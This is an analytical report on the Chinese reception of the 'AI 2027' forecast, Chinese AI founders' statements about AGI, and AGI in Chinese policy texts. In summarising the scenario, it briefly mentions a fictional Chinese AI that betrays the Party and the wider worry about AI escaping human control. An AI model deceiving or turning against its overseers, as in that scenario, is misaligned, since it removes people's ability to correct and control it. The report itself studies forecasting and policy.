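| Post by "AI Fish PhD" on Weibo, a microblog site | 4 | Not given | Brief mention of the race |
| Liu Wei's personal blog | 4 | Not given | Covered in detail |
| Video by 7okis on Bilibili, a video site | 5 | 105 | Mostly covered |
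| "AI 2027: A Science Fiction Article" on Juejin | 5 | 24 | Covered |
| Subtitled podcast excerpt on Bilibili | 6 | 844 | Absent |
| Liu Pangpang's post on Tencent News | 6 | Not given | One line and a joke |
| Summary on Yumiok.com | 6 | Not given | Absent |

By the researchers' own descriptions, five of the nine items (56%) cover the race between the United States and China, although the researchers concluded that many leave it out. That share is close to the 60% that AI Frontiers found among the "AI 2027" articles in its larger sample. AI Era's article, the most widely distributed, left China out.

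### AI Era's timeline

AI Era's headline announced that superintelligence would take over the world in 2027 and turn people into NPCs, the background characters of a video game. The article's eight-entry timeline skips from early to late 2026 and then to March 2027, so it leaves out "China Wakes Up" (mid-2026) and "China Steals Agent-2" (February 2027), both headings in the original. The article ends with critics who called the forecast unscientific or unrealistic.

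AI Era probably dropped both headings about China on purpose, since an editor who wanted a dramatic story would be unlikely to skip the theft of the world's most powerful AI. The gaps alone don't prove this, because AI Era kept only four of the scenario's first nine headings, and an editor choosing four at random would have dropped both more than a quarter of the time.

Some of the other omissions look less deliberate. AI Era wrote that the 71-page forecast had 76 pages. Yumiok.com repeated the mistake, listed similar milestones and also left out China, so its author probably worked from AI Era's article and never had to decide what to cut.

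The podcast excerpt shows the first 46 minutes of a three-hour interview with Kokotajlo and one of his co-authors. The researchers suspected that the uploader cut the rest, including a section called "Race with China", to avoid sensitive subjects. But the uploader kept the first four sections in their original order, and the next one, on whether superintelligence can transform science, is hardly sensitive, so the uploader may have just got tired of subtitling.

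A column in Taiwan's Business Weekly is a useful comparison because Chinese censors have no power over the magazine. The column appeared on 24 April, and its writer posted the English text in the comments under the LessWrong study. It mentions China only as the target of American chip controls and leaves out DeepCent, the theft and the threat to Taiwan itself. A writer can therefore omit the race simply because the safety warnings seem more important.

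### The Zhihu thread

Readers gave their own opinions mainly on Zhihu, where someone asked on 4 April what people thought of the forecast. The thread received at least 36 answers, and Zhihu locked it on 7 April after it became a trending post, so it records only first reactions. Several people mentioned Geoffrey Hinton, Ilya Sutskever, Amodei or Aschenbrenner, which suggests they already followed the Western debate.

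The most substantial criticism came from a user called Hu Yiming, who placed the forecast in an "AGI Manhattan Consensus" around OpenAI. He accepted that AI might advance quickly but questioned the forecast's assumptions about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He also warned against developing AGI behind closed doors. Two other users dismissed the forecast as half science fiction and suspected it was meant to influence American policy.

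Another user, Arima Kana, took it more seriously because Kokotajlo had been right before. His 2021 scenario, published more than a year before ChatGPT, had predicted sweeping American controls on exports of AI chips.

Many commenters objected to China's role as the antagonist. One asked why former OpenAI staff hated China when, by the commenter's figure, 28% of the company's people were Chinese immigrants. Others wanted China to take Taiwan or be tougher on the United States. A reader of the study on LessWrong thought the theft of the weights did the most harm to the scenario's reception in China. This reader argued that Chinese people have been proud of their technology companies since DeepSeek's success, and that a story in which China has to steal its best model puts them off the rest of the scenario.

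The researchers describe the thread as more honest and unfiltered than the articles. It was more political, but much of the political comment carried little risk for people in China, such as accusing Americans of bias or calling for reunification with Taiwan. The thread therefore doesn't show that people could have discussed other parts of the scenario, such as the Chinese AI that betrays the Party, just as freely.

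### Calling it science fiction

The short post on Juejin, a website for programmers, covers the race, the stolen model, Taiwan and both endings. The author calls the forecast a science fiction article in the title, and the researchers think this label allowed the author to discuss sensitive subjects. The author might equally have meant that the forecast was science fiction, as the dismissive commenters on Zhihu did. The post had 24 views by 18 April, so censors may never have seen it.

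The other items don't show that writers needed the science fiction label. The Weibo poster insisted the forecast was not science fiction and still mentioned the race. Liu Wei covered the nationalised research, the theft and the treacherous Chinese AI in a serious analysis on his blog, disguising China only with a common nickname, "East Big" (东大). He may be safer than most because he uses WordPress, which is hard to run from inside China, and the researchers wondered whether he lives abroad.

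### From 105 views to over a million

The researchers found low engagement "across the board", while AI Frontiers later estimated that over a million people had read about "AI 2027" in Chinese. Both can be right, because the researchers had no figure for AI Era's article, which appeared on an account with millions of followers and then on two large news sites. The Zhihu thread had more than 99% of the views they could count, and the other three items with figures had fewer than 1,000 together. Low engagement therefore fairly describes the small posts, but may not describe AI Era's article.

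The million views are spread over about a year and some twenty items, most of which had at least 1,000 views. AI Frontiers put the Zhihu threads on "AI 2027" at nearly 200,000 views, so the other items would have to average about 40,000 each. If the April thread is one of those Zhihu threads, it got most of its readers within weeks of the scenario's release.

The study's view count for the one full Chinese translation it found needs checking. It gives 105 views both to that translation, which someone made with Google's Gemini 2.5 model, and to 7okis's video, which translates and summarises the scenario aloud. The matching figures, and the absence of a separate entry for the translation, suggest that these are the same item. But the video isn't a full translation, because 7okis skipped the protests against the Chinese government in one ending and left out the other ending altogether. The post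 doesn't show whether the researchers described the video loosely, copied a number into the wrong place or found two obscure items with the same count.

### Censorship as a signal

The LessWrong study also proposes a way to find out how seriously Beijing takes AGI. Its authors noticed that the website of "AI 2027" was accessible from China without special software, despite its coup scenarios and democratic revolution. If Chinese leaders came to see AGI as a matter of national security, the researchers expected three changes:

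- Authorities would block foreign AGI forecasts more consistently, especially those that show China competing with the United States.
- They would control Chinese discussion of AI more tightly, and the opinions they allowed would become more uniform.
- Officially approved messages about China's AI capabilities and ambitions would appear.

In May 2026, AI Frontiers found that "AI 2027" and the other three essays still appeared to be freely accessible.

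There is some evidence of tighter control, but it points to a different motive. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* describes censors removing posts about self-driving car crashes, and state media comparing worries about taxi drivers' jobs to those of the Luddites. The newspaper suggests that officials may be silencing pessimists because the government is promoting AI as an economic engine. That would produce the tighter control the researchers expected even if officials had not thought about AGI.

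Xi Jinping spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2026, and DigiChina's *Forum* suggests that his words could indicate more worry about AI behaving unpredictably. The day before, the Party's main theory journal published an essay on human control of AI. The essay's idea of control seems to include keeping human judgement and power, while Western debate focuses on superintelligence destroying humanity. The speech and the essay show that the leadership thinks about AI risk, but not that it is racing to AGI.

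On the researchers' reasoning, the open website suggests that AGI is not yet a security priority in Beijing. There are several other explanations:

- Censors concentrate on material that could bring crowds onto the streets, and few people had seen most of these posts.
- The national firewall works from a list of banned sites, and one reader of the study noted that even popular new sites can take months to get onto it. This explains the first weeks better than the following year.
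- The state may tolerate a prediction when it would not tolerate a call to action, particularly if officials find the prediction useful.
- Leaders who take AGI very seriously might simply keep their discussions off the public internet.

Continued access to the AI 2027 site in China is only weak evidence that Beijing does not treat AGI as a security priority. For a rough calculation, suppose the chance that Beijing does treat it as one is 50%, that a worried government would block the site 30% of the time, and that an unworried one would do so 5% of the time. The fact that the site is still open then lowers the chance from 50% to 42%, whereas a block would have raised it to 86%.

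Omissions by writers are even weaker evidence. A journalist who cuts a passage about the Party is guessing what might get an account deleted, and would probably cut the same passage from an essay on trade. The researchers admitted that outsiders can't easily tell whether a writer, an editor or an official made a given cut.

### What Chinese readers could learn

The compute forecasts in *AI 2027* were hardly new. In the scenario, OpenBrain trains its Agent-1 model on 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 200 times GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵, and releases it in early 2026. At the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch reports, a 200-fold increase takes about 3.3 years. Counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023, that trend would produce such a model around mid-2026.

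The forecasts of research speed contained more new material. AI 2027 defines a "progress multiplier", which measures how much faster a laboratory improves its algorithms with AI than without. A multiplier of 1.5 means a week and a half of progress every week. AI 2027 puts the multiplier at 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027 and 4 once AI can do all the coding. The last increase is small because experiments still take time and other parts of research become the bottleneck. AI 2027 also attributes about half of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to compute, which AI assistants don't speed up in this calculation, so a multiplier of 4 makes overall progress 2.5 times as fast.

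Liu Pangpang gave Tencent's readers some of these numbers, with multipliers of 4 for superhuman coders, 100 for AI that can do any remote job and 2,000 for superintelligence. The multipliers are guesses, so a laboratory could do little with them except compare them with its own experience of coding agents.

Chinese officials know their country's chips and plans better than the five Americans who wrote AI 2027. The scenario is useful to them because it shows what well-informed Americans expect China to do, which they can't observe themselves. AI 2027 drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It forecast that China would steal model weights, and that Washington would respond with sabotage and move forces towards Taiwan. An official who read only AI Era's version would have learned the compute figure, which was easy to find elsewhere, and missed all of this.

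### After the mid-2026 date

Liu Pangpang kept the mid-2026 entry about China waking up and asked whether China hadn't already woken up. The researchers took this to mean the Chinese public, whose interest in AI had grown since DeepSeek's R1, rather than the state.

*AI 2027 Tracker*, created by someone who works on AI adoption in Hamburg, compares 53 of the scenario's predictions with events. About a year after the scenario came out, it rated 27 of them as confirmed, ahead or on track. That is 51% of all the predictions, or 61% of the 44 that could be tested by then. Software agents collect the evidence, and the tracker's creator approves each change of status.

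Capabilities had mostly come later than AI 2027 predicted. It forecast a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best model reached 74.5%. Some dangers came early, as when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown security flaws about a year before AI 2027 predicted that AI would.

The prediction that China would nationalise AI research looks wrong on timing, or at least on form. Traders on Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*, a small play-money market, put the chance at 9%. In May 2026 Transformer saw no concerted move to pool the country's compute. That summer Xi talked about openness, whereas in the scenario he would by then have been moving China's best researchers into a secure zone at Tianwan. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo et al., 2026) discusses what his open AI strategy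 means for competition with the United States.

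## What Chinese company leaders say about AGI, and what they cite

Some Chinese company founders chose AGI as their goal years before mid-2026, when the General Secretary in the *AI 2027* scenario commits China to it by ordering its laboratories to pool their research. High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, announced the goal in April 2023, fourteen months before "Situational Awareness" appeared. Two years before that announcement, it had already bought most of the chips it would need. The dates of such purchases are better evidence than the founders' own explanations, which they usually gave while looking for staff, customers or money.

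### High-Flyer's ten thousand GPUs

Liang Wenfeng, who founded High-Flyer to trade shares with computer models, gave his first public interview in May 2023 to the journalist Lily Yu (于丽丽) of An Yong, an offshoot of the business news site 36Kr. According to *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023), the fund had 100 GPUs in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019. It spent about 200 million yuan on a supercomputer with 1,100 GPUs, and two years later 1 billion yuan on another with about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips.

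Fortune (2025), citing the Financial Times, also dates the large purchases to 2021, before Washington restricted chip exports to China. One of Liang's business partners remembered him as a nerdy man with a terrible haircut who talked about a 10,000-chip cluster for training his own models. The partner said nobody took him seriously.

Liang said that a few of the chips would have been enough for investing. An A100 can theoretically perform about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. With each chip running at 40% of that speed, the cluster could have repeated GPT-3's training run in about three days, and GPT-4's, which used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, in about six months.

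Liang said he had been curious about the limits of AI and that AlexNet and GPT-3 had shaped his thinking. AlexNet, a neural network, made far fewer errors than its rivals at recognising images in 2012. He said GPT-3 made it clear in 2020 that progress would take a great deal of compute, although most people still didn't understand this in 2021.

If Liang's account is right, a Western research result helped bring about one of the most important chip purchases in Chinese AI. The timing fits, because the purchase came after GPT-3 and before ChatGPT. But he was responding to a working model and its published results, and Epoch AI did not yet exist. GPT-3 may also have mattered less than he suggests. High-Flyer had already increased its number of GPUs tenfold between 2015 and 2019, and Liang described this growth as a habit, since researchers who finish a small experiment always want to run a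 larger one. He also gave this account after ChatGPT had made the purchase look brilliant.

| Date | Chinese companies | Western research and products |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | High-Flyer has 1,000 GPUs; Tang Jie's group at Tsinghua founds Zhipu | |
| 2020 | | OpenAI's scaling-law paper and GPT-3 |
| 2021 | High-Flyer buys about 10,000 A100s | |
| 2022 | Hiring for the future DeepSeek begins late in the year | Epoch AI launches; OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
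| April and May 2023 | High-Flyer announces its AGI goal and founds DeepSeek | |
| February 2024 | ByteDance describes training on more than 10,000 GPUs | |
| June 2024 | | "Situational Awareness" |
| April 2025 | | "AI 2027" |

ChatGPT more likely prompted the founding of DeepSeek than the purchase of the chips, because Liang said hiring began when ChatGPT became popular. A second Fortune article (2025) gives a less idealistic account, in which High-Flyer suffered losses after regulators cracked down on trading firms like it, and moved into a field the government favoured. This could explain the 2023 announcement, but it is harder to see why it would have led the fund to buy the chips in 2021.

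ByteDance had also accepted the case for scaling before the first of the four American essays came out. *MegaScale*, a presentation by ByteDance and Peking University researchers (Jiang, Lin et al., 2024), states on one of its first slides that "The power behind LLMs is scaling" and cites OpenAI's 2020 paper. The next slide gives that paper's formula for training compute. The accompanying paper describes a production system for training on more than 10,000 GPUs, which could not have been built in the four months between February and June 2024.

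### Liang's forecasts, from 2023 to 2026

In 2023 Liang told 于 that DeepSeek would "do AGI", but he gave no date. The company would start with language models because they already showed early signs of AGI. He wanted to test a conjecture that human thought may itself be a process of weaving language, in which case human-like AI could grow out of a language model. He also expected both large companies and startups to have their own models within a year, because all such models rested on published papers and code.

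In July 2024, Liang told Yu in their second interview that AGI could take two, five or ten years but would come in our lifetimes. ChinaTalk published a translation as *Deepseek*. He named no source and described no method, and said that people inside DeepSeek did not agree on a roadmap. "Situational Awareness" had come out a month earlier with a much more precise forecast, but neither Liang nor Yu mentioned it. Yu asked about scaling, since OpenAI had not yet produced GPT-5 and some people were losing faith. Liang was fairly optimistic and said that OpenAI was not a god.

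Liang's most exact figure in that interview was an estimate of how far Chinese laboratories had fallen behind. He thought the best of them needed twice the compute of the best foreign ones because of weaker model designs and training methods, and twice as much again because they made poorer use of data, which adds up to four times the compute for the same result. Aschenbrenner estimated in his essay that better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.2 a year. At that rate, a fourfold gap amounts to about fourteen months, which agrees with the "one or two years" that Liang said people usually quoted. But Liang made his estimate without using this Western trend, and in his view the real gap was between originality and imitation rather than one of time.

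Liang also complained that Chinese companies had spent thirty years waiting at home for Moore's law to deliver better hardware every eighteen months, and were now treating the scaling law the same way. Generations of Western researchers, he said, had worked to make both come true. Forecasters who extrapolate trends can easily forget this work too, and the need for it is a better argument for doing research than any predicted date for AGI.

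### The investor meeting of 2026

Liang's most detailed account of how he expects AGI to arrive comes from a meeting with investors, which OODA Loop's *DeepSeek’s Liang Wenfeng Breaks His Silence* dates to 20 May 2026. Minutes leaked in late July, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed the circulating transcripts, so his exact words are uncertain.

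In the Chinese transcript, he describes AI progress as a staircase. Models learned to reason step by step in 2025 and were learning to act as agents in 2026. The next step is continual learning, the ability to pick up a job over weeks as a new employee does. A model that could do this could develop its own successor. Robots would come last, because by then AI could do most of the work of building them. He said prophets had long ago expected a singularity when AI began to improve itself, but he thought the process would be gradual.

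Liang's only apparent reference to AGI forecasters is his mention of the prophets, with whom he disagreed. But he accepted a good part of what they claim. In the translation published by The Low Down (2026), an investor asked whether AGI had any critical point, and Liang said no, but added that progress may become non-linear once AI speeds up AI research. DeepSeek now wants each model to help build the next one, and he said the current models were already very useful for this when working with people. "AI 2027" rests on the same idea, but Liang could have reached it by watching his own engineers work, without reading the scenario.

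On scaling, Liang said he could see no ceiling for language models in either country. In the Chinese transcript, he mentions talk in Silicon Valley that scaling had reached its limit. He says that might be true there, but that Chinese companies were nowhere near the limit because they lacked the chips.

Liang estimated that the largest American models use about 800 billion parameters for each token, while the largest Chinese ones use tens of billions. He didn't say whether the American figure came from outside estimates, tests of the models or someone with inside knowledge. The figure influenced his decision that DeepSeek would not try to compete at that size for now and would run its experiments on smaller models.

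Some of what Liang told the investors helped his case with them, since a huge shortage of chips is a good reason to spend their money on chips. But he had more at stake than anyone else in the meeting. Sinocism (2026), translating a Chinese article, reports that DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan, including 20 billion from Liang, 10 billion from Tencent and 1 billion from a national AI fund. His investment is strong evidence that he believes the company will be worth a great deal. It is weaker evidence of what he believes about AGI, because he also told the investors that DeepSeek could live off selling access to its models if technical progress stopped.

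### Four leaders in January 2026

On 10 January 2026, Tsinghua and Zhipu held the AGI-Next summit in Beijing, with speakers from Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translated about half of a 40-page transcript, so it may leave out a passing mention of an American essay. The table shows the speakers' remarks alongside Liang's and a later talk by Yao Shunyu, one of the speakers.

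| Speaker | Date and setting | Goal or forecast | Reason given | Source named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek | May 2023, interview | Build AGI, starting with language models | Curiosity; thought may be a form of language | AlexNet, GPT-3, open papers and code |
| Liang Wenfeng | July 2024, interview | AGI in two, five or ten years | Models can teach themselves mathematics and code | None |
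| Yang Zhilin, Moonshot | January 2026, summit | Keep developing AGI | Stopping would limit what civilisation can achieve | A conversation with Kimi, his own model |
| Tang Jie, Zhipu | January 2026, summit | A new kind of training method in 2026 | More scaling brings too little for its cost | None |
| Lin Junyang, Alibaba | January 2026, summit | Steady progress; 20% chance that a Chinese company leads in three to five years | The United States has far more compute | None |
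| Yao Shunyu, Tencent | January 2026, summit | AI that improves itself, arriving gradually | It has already begun | Claude and the coding tool Cursor |
| Liang Wenfeng | May 2026, investors (unconfirmed) | AGI after continual learning, with no sudden jump | AI speeds up AI research | DeepSeek's own use of its models |
| Yao Shunyu | June 2026, Tencent conference | A long race that has only just begun | AI today is like the personal computer in the 1970s | Opinion in Silicon Valley, which he rejects |

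The sources these leaders name are mostly AI models and products. As evidence, Yao said that Claude had written 95% of the code of its own project and that Cursor retrained its models on user data every few hours. The summit took place sixteen days before Amodei's essay reported that AI wrote most of Anthropic's code, so at least one senior researcher in China already had a figure for AI-written code by then. Yang asked Kimi why people should go on developing AGI, and passed on its answer that giving up would mean giving up the upper bound of human civilisation.

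Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, had gone further than any of them in September 2025, when he told Alibaba's annual cloud conference that AGI was only a starting point and superintelligence the final goal. Alibaba sells the computing this would require, and many in the audience were its customers. Lin, who led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, sounded very different less than four months later.

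### Trend figures without a source

The summit's speakers used numbers like those in Western trend research, but didn't say where they got them. Li Guangmi, who moderated the panel, said that compute at every leading model company grows about tenfold a year. Epoch's figure for training compute is fivefold a year. Over two years, Li's rate gives a 100-fold increase and Epoch's gives a 25-fold increase. Li may have meant all of a company's compute, though, and not just its largest training run.

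Li also said that AI agents could work for three to five hours and complete what takes a person one or two days, and that people expected this to reach one or two weeks during 2026. This closely resembles METR's series on the length of tasks that models can finish. Li credited conversations with researchers, who may well have had METR's chart in mind, but the public record doesn't confirm this because people in the field repeat such figures without naming the source.

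Lin said that American compute might exceed "ours" by 10 to 100 times. In Pilz and colleagues' dataset, the American share was about five times China's. If Lin was comparing the two countries, his range is 2 to 20 times their figure, so he evidently didn't take it from them. If he was comparing individual laboratories, he was relying on something closer to his own experience. He said most of Alibaba's compute went to serving customers, while OpenAI and others could put a huge amount into research on the next generation.

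Lin also described a forecast he had failed to make. In 2021 Alibaba's chip team asked him whether models would still be Transformers in three years, the time it takes to bring out a chip, and whether they would still handle images as well as text. Lin answered that he didn't even know whether he would still be at Alibaba. Models did remain Transformers and did still handle both, and he deeply regrets not pushing the chip team harder.

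This is a rare example of a Chinese company that wanted a forecast for a specific decision and went without one. Western work might not have filled the gap. The chip team could have used trend research like Epoch's to estimate how much compute models would need in 2024, but Lin's colleagues were asking about design, which a curve of training compute doesn't cover. The scaling papers of 2020 might have helped a little more, since they gave reasons to think that the Transformer would keep improving with size.

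### The doubters

Lin argued that AI develops linearly and only feels exponential to the people who watch it. He said even ChatGPT looked like linear growth to those who worked on large models. When Li asked whether memory would bring a breakthrough by 2026, Lin thought it would take at least another year.

This conflicts less with the American forecasts than it seems to. At Epoch's growth rate, compute rises tenfold about every seventeen months, and on a scaling curve each tenfold increase brings a similar improvement, so exponential growth in compute produces regular steps. Aschenbrenner's essay counts progress in the same steps. Aschenbrenner and Lin differ over what happens when AI starts to do the research itself, which Aschenbrenner expects to make the steps come much faster. Yao addressed this question at the summit and called the change gradual. Liang, who describes progress as non-linear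 with no critical point, falls somewhere between these views.

Yao rejected short timelines more directly at a Tencent conference on 5 June 2026. He said many people in Silicon Valley believe that everyone will be out of work in two years and that they must earn what they can before then and retire. He answered that AI had only just begun, as 李 (2026) reported for the Chinese news site Huanqiu. Yao had worked at OpenAI, so he was certainly aware of the forecasts.

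But Yao had a reason to prefer a long race. He was responding to the complaint that Tencent was slow, and *10 Key Reflections on China's Tech Giant Tencent's AI Second Half* (Jiang, 2026) describes outsiders also asking whether the company was spending enough on AI. A company that started late would like there to be plenty of time left. Like a founder's promise of AGI to investors, Yao's view should be discounted for self-interest, though his interest favors a longer timeline rather than a shorter one.

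Lin's and Tang's doubts deserve more weight, because both speakers had reasons not to voice them. Lin called Li's question about China's chances dangerous, since a speaker at such an event isn't supposed to pour cold water on everything. He then put the chances at 20% and called that very optimistic. Tang told the summit that China's lead in open models might have made people feel good while the gap with the United States was still widening, because the best American models are closed. Zhipu had just gone public, so his remark was probably unwelcome to its shareholders. But both men had other interests too. Tang also suggested that the government might help give young researchers more time for risky work, and Li closed the panel with an appeal for more capital and compute, which is easier to make for an industry that is behind.

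The speakers doubt the speed of progress and China's place in it. None of these remarks is about alignment or the danger of losing control, the main worry in two of the four American essays.

### People who changed sides of the Pacific

Researchers who change employers can also bring far more knowledge than any publication contains. Yao became Tencent's chief AI scientist after working at OpenAI, and Wu Yonghui made a similar move from Google to ByteDance. Either would know the compute figures that Epoch has to estimate, as well as things that no outsider estimates, such as which expensive experiments failed. Contracts forbid them to share most of this, and there is no public evidence that they did.

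Yao's public remarks are mostly about how to work. He told the summit that Chinese researchers prefer safe problems. He said a Chinese team can master pre-training within months once somebody has shown that it works, but few people want to spend a year on long-term memory without knowing whether it can be done. He attributed this partly to Chinese companies having started on such things in 2023, a year after OpenAI. He also thought that Chinese laboratories cared too much about benchmark rankings, and praised DeepSeek for caring less. Asked which company was most likely to lead the next change of method, he named OpenAI.

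Such knowledge goes out of date within a year or two as methods change. Lin's talk in January showed a cheaper way to update it, through conversation. He had just returned from the San Francisco Bay Area, and he quoted what people at DeepMind had told him about their work.

DeepSeek is evidence against the view that staff returning from abroad explain China's progress. In an interview translated by ChinaTalk, Liang said that the team behind the 2024 V2 model included no such returnees. Most were new graduates, doctoral students in their fourth or fifth year, or people a few years out of university. One of them had the idea for the model's most admired feature, a way of cutting the memory a model needs while it runs, after summarising how earlier designs had changed. The team then spent months making it work.

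## AGI, superintelligence and foreign forecasts in Chinese policy

Some Chinese AI founders talk openly about AGI, but the government rarely mentions it. Four texts from the Communist Party and the State Council, China's cabinet, have set the direction of AI policy since 2017. At least two of them refer to AGI, each in a single phrase, and none appears to give a date for it or name a foreign forecast. Chinese plans and meeting readouts hardly ever cite sources, so the lack of names is only weak evidence that policymakers don't use foreign forecasts.

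### What the four texts contain

In July 2017 the State Council published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aims to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, explain that Chinese leaders then thought of AI mainly as a set of applications, such as facial recognition, speech recognition and factory automation. The 2030 target therefore concerned China's rank among countries, not when machines would match people.

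The date in the 2017 plan led Chinese provinces and cities to write their own AI strategies, build research parks and offer subsidies to attract companies. Officials would probably respond to a date for AGI in the same way, so it matters that the later texts don't give one. The 2017 plan also alarmed Americans. Transformer traces the American fear of losing an AI race to the plan's publication, when the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS compared the contest to the space race.

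The Politburo addressed AGI in April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In one sentence of the readout from a meeting on the economy, it called on the country to attach importance to developing general AI, create a good environment for innovation and guard against risks, but it set no target.

The State Council's "AI Plus" opinions of August 2025 set targets for how widely people use AI. Synced's *The Nation Sets the Tone for “AI Plus”* (2025) lists them without mentioning AGI. By 2027, more than 70% of the relevant users should have new-generation smart devices and AI agents, and by 2030 more than 90%. By 2035, China should have entered a new stage as an "intelligent society". The devices include AI phones and computers, so replacing old phones could bring the country much closer to these targets.

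Synced cited METR's finding that the length of task AI agents can complete doubles about every seven months, and concluded that passing 90% by 2030 was likely to be "a natural progression". This doesn't follow, because METR measures what agents can do, while the number of people who use them also depends on price, reliability and habit. But it is a clear example of a Western trend being used to support a judgement about a Chinese policy target. Synced's journalists made that judgement one day after the policy appeared, and there is no sign that the policy's drafters made the same calculation.

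The 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, covers policy to 2030. According to DigiChina's forum on the plan, the document mentions AI 52 times, compared with six in the previous plan. It mentions AGI only once, to encourage researchers to explore paths towards it. The government's 2026 work report, issued at the same time, doesn't mention AGI. Johanna Costigan, a forum contributor, concludes that Beijing considers AGI a worthwhile long-term pursuit but not an urgent one.

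Costigan also argues that the plan's term, 通用人工智能, means "general-purpose" AI and lacks the American emphasis on human-like intelligence. She may be reading too much into the wording, since another contributor, Paul Triolo, translates the same phrase as artificial general intelligence, and Chinese scientists commonly use it as the equivalent of AGI. The plan's modest verb, "explore", is better evidence for her conclusion.

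| Text | What it contains on AGI | Dated targets |
|---|---|---|
| AI development plan, 2017 | No target | World leadership in AI by 2030 |
| Politburo readout, April 2023 | Attach importance to developing it | None |
| "AI Plus" opinions, August 2025 | No target | 70% use of smart devices and agents by 2027, 90% by 2030 |
| 15th Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | Explore paths towards it | None for AGI |

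These texts contain no evidence of a Chinese state programme to reach AGI by a fixed year. The Five-Year Plan calls for exploring very large computing clusters, which such a programme would need, but companies also need them to train and run ordinary models. Among the plan's wider aims, DigiChina's contributors emphasise making better use of existing chips, reducing dependence on foreign ones and spreading AI through industry.

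### How foreign ideas reach officials

In Matt Sheehan's account of Chinese rulemaking, academics, journalists and company researchers outside government play an important role. They follow foreign debates, argue about them in Chinese and put forward ideas that ministries can adopt. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* uses Sheehan's term for them, the "world of ideas", and credits them with inspiring, framing and shaping policy.

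Chinese scholars and companies can change a rule. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, published a draft regulation that would have required developers to guarantee the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all their training data and outputs. Singer and Sheehan describe how scholars held roundtables and published specific amendments while Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly. The final version, released in July, contained many of the proposed changes. The debate was about a Chinese draft, though, and foreign forecasts don't seem to have played a part in it.

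The state also has a monitoring system of roughly 100,000 people, which CSET has studied. An organisation of that size is unlikely to have missed "Situational Awareness" or "AI 2027". But its main job is to find technology that China lacks, and its digests for officials aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether it treated the essays as serious forecasts, evidence of American intentions or science fiction.

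China's counterpart to the foreign AI safety institutes is the best example of a foreign idea that outsiders can partly trace into Chinese policy. Britain and the United States set up government institutes to study the dangers of advanced models after the first AI safety summit, which Britain hosted in November 2023 and China attended. Well-known Western scientists urged China to set up its own. In July 2024 a meeting of the Party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety. A month later, Sheehan (2024) judged in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that safety had become a higher priority for Beijing but remained tied up with geopolitical competition.

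Around the time DeepSeek released R1, sixteen Chinese companies announced safety commitments very similar to those that companies from around the world had made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The China AI Safety and Development Association followed in February 2025, on the sidelines of the Paris summit. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) identify several of the people behind it, including Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Andrew Yao, a computer scientist; and Xue Lan, an outside adviser to the State Council. All three already had close ties to the government and to foreign experts.

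China's creation of the association counts as a changed decision, since it would hardly have set up a counterpart to foreign institutes if none had existed. However, the association differs from those institutes. It mainly represents China in international talks and advises the government, and as of mid-2025 it didn't appear to be set up to test advanced models, which the British and American institutes do. It is a network of existing Chinese institutions, so the government didn't have to choose one over the others. Its founders were copying an institution, so any influence from Western forecasts of AGI would have been indirect, through the fears that had led other governments to set up institutes.

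### Scientists who doubt that scale leads to AGI

Officials who consult Chinese scientists about AGI hear much scepticism. Li Guojie is a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering and chief scientist at the computing institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In *Historic Breakthroughs and Great Challenges in Intelligent Computing Technology* (2025), he accepts that large models are a historic breakthrough but argues that the scaling law may have reached its ceiling.

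Li's evidence comes largely from Westerners who helped make the case for scale. He credits Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, with the idea that general methods backed by computing power work best in the long run. He reports that Sutton now thinks language models will not lead to AGI and prefers Yann LeCun's proposal for "world models", which learn how their surroundings behave. He also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that usable new training data is almost exhausted. His references include Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", OpenAI's scaling paper and Stanford's AI Index, a yearly collection of AI statistics, but none for the recent remarks by Sutton and Sutskever.

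His conclusion is milder than his heading. He compares scaling with Moore's law, which companies kept extending despite years of announcements that it was over. He writes that larger models may likewise keep improving for several years, but that no technology can advance in one direction forever. He also notes that giving a trained model more computing time improves its answers, an approach DeepSeek's R1 demonstrated a few weeks later. His doubts are about making pre-training bigger. He thinks China doesn't have enough compute and names the shortage as the near-term bottleneck, although he reports that computing centres serving mainly companies typically use only 10 to 15% of their capacity.

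Li advises against worrying about when AGI will come, arguing that the term has no strict definition and that AGI will arrive gradually, not through one sudden invention. He considers it more urgent to distil general models into smaller ones for particular industries. "AI Plus" took much the same direction seven months later, but it was already under way when he wrote, so his article can't have started it.

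Li writes that "some experts" expect high-quality training text to run out by 2026, and follows this with Gartner's forecast about synthetic data. The first forecast probably came from Epoch AI, though it seems to have reached Li without attribution. Epoch AI's researchers believe compute is important, but Li uses the forecast to support his doubts about scaling. CAICT put the same two forecasts together in its December 2024 report, and Li submitted his article in the middle of that month. One may have copied the other, or both may have used the same Chinese source.

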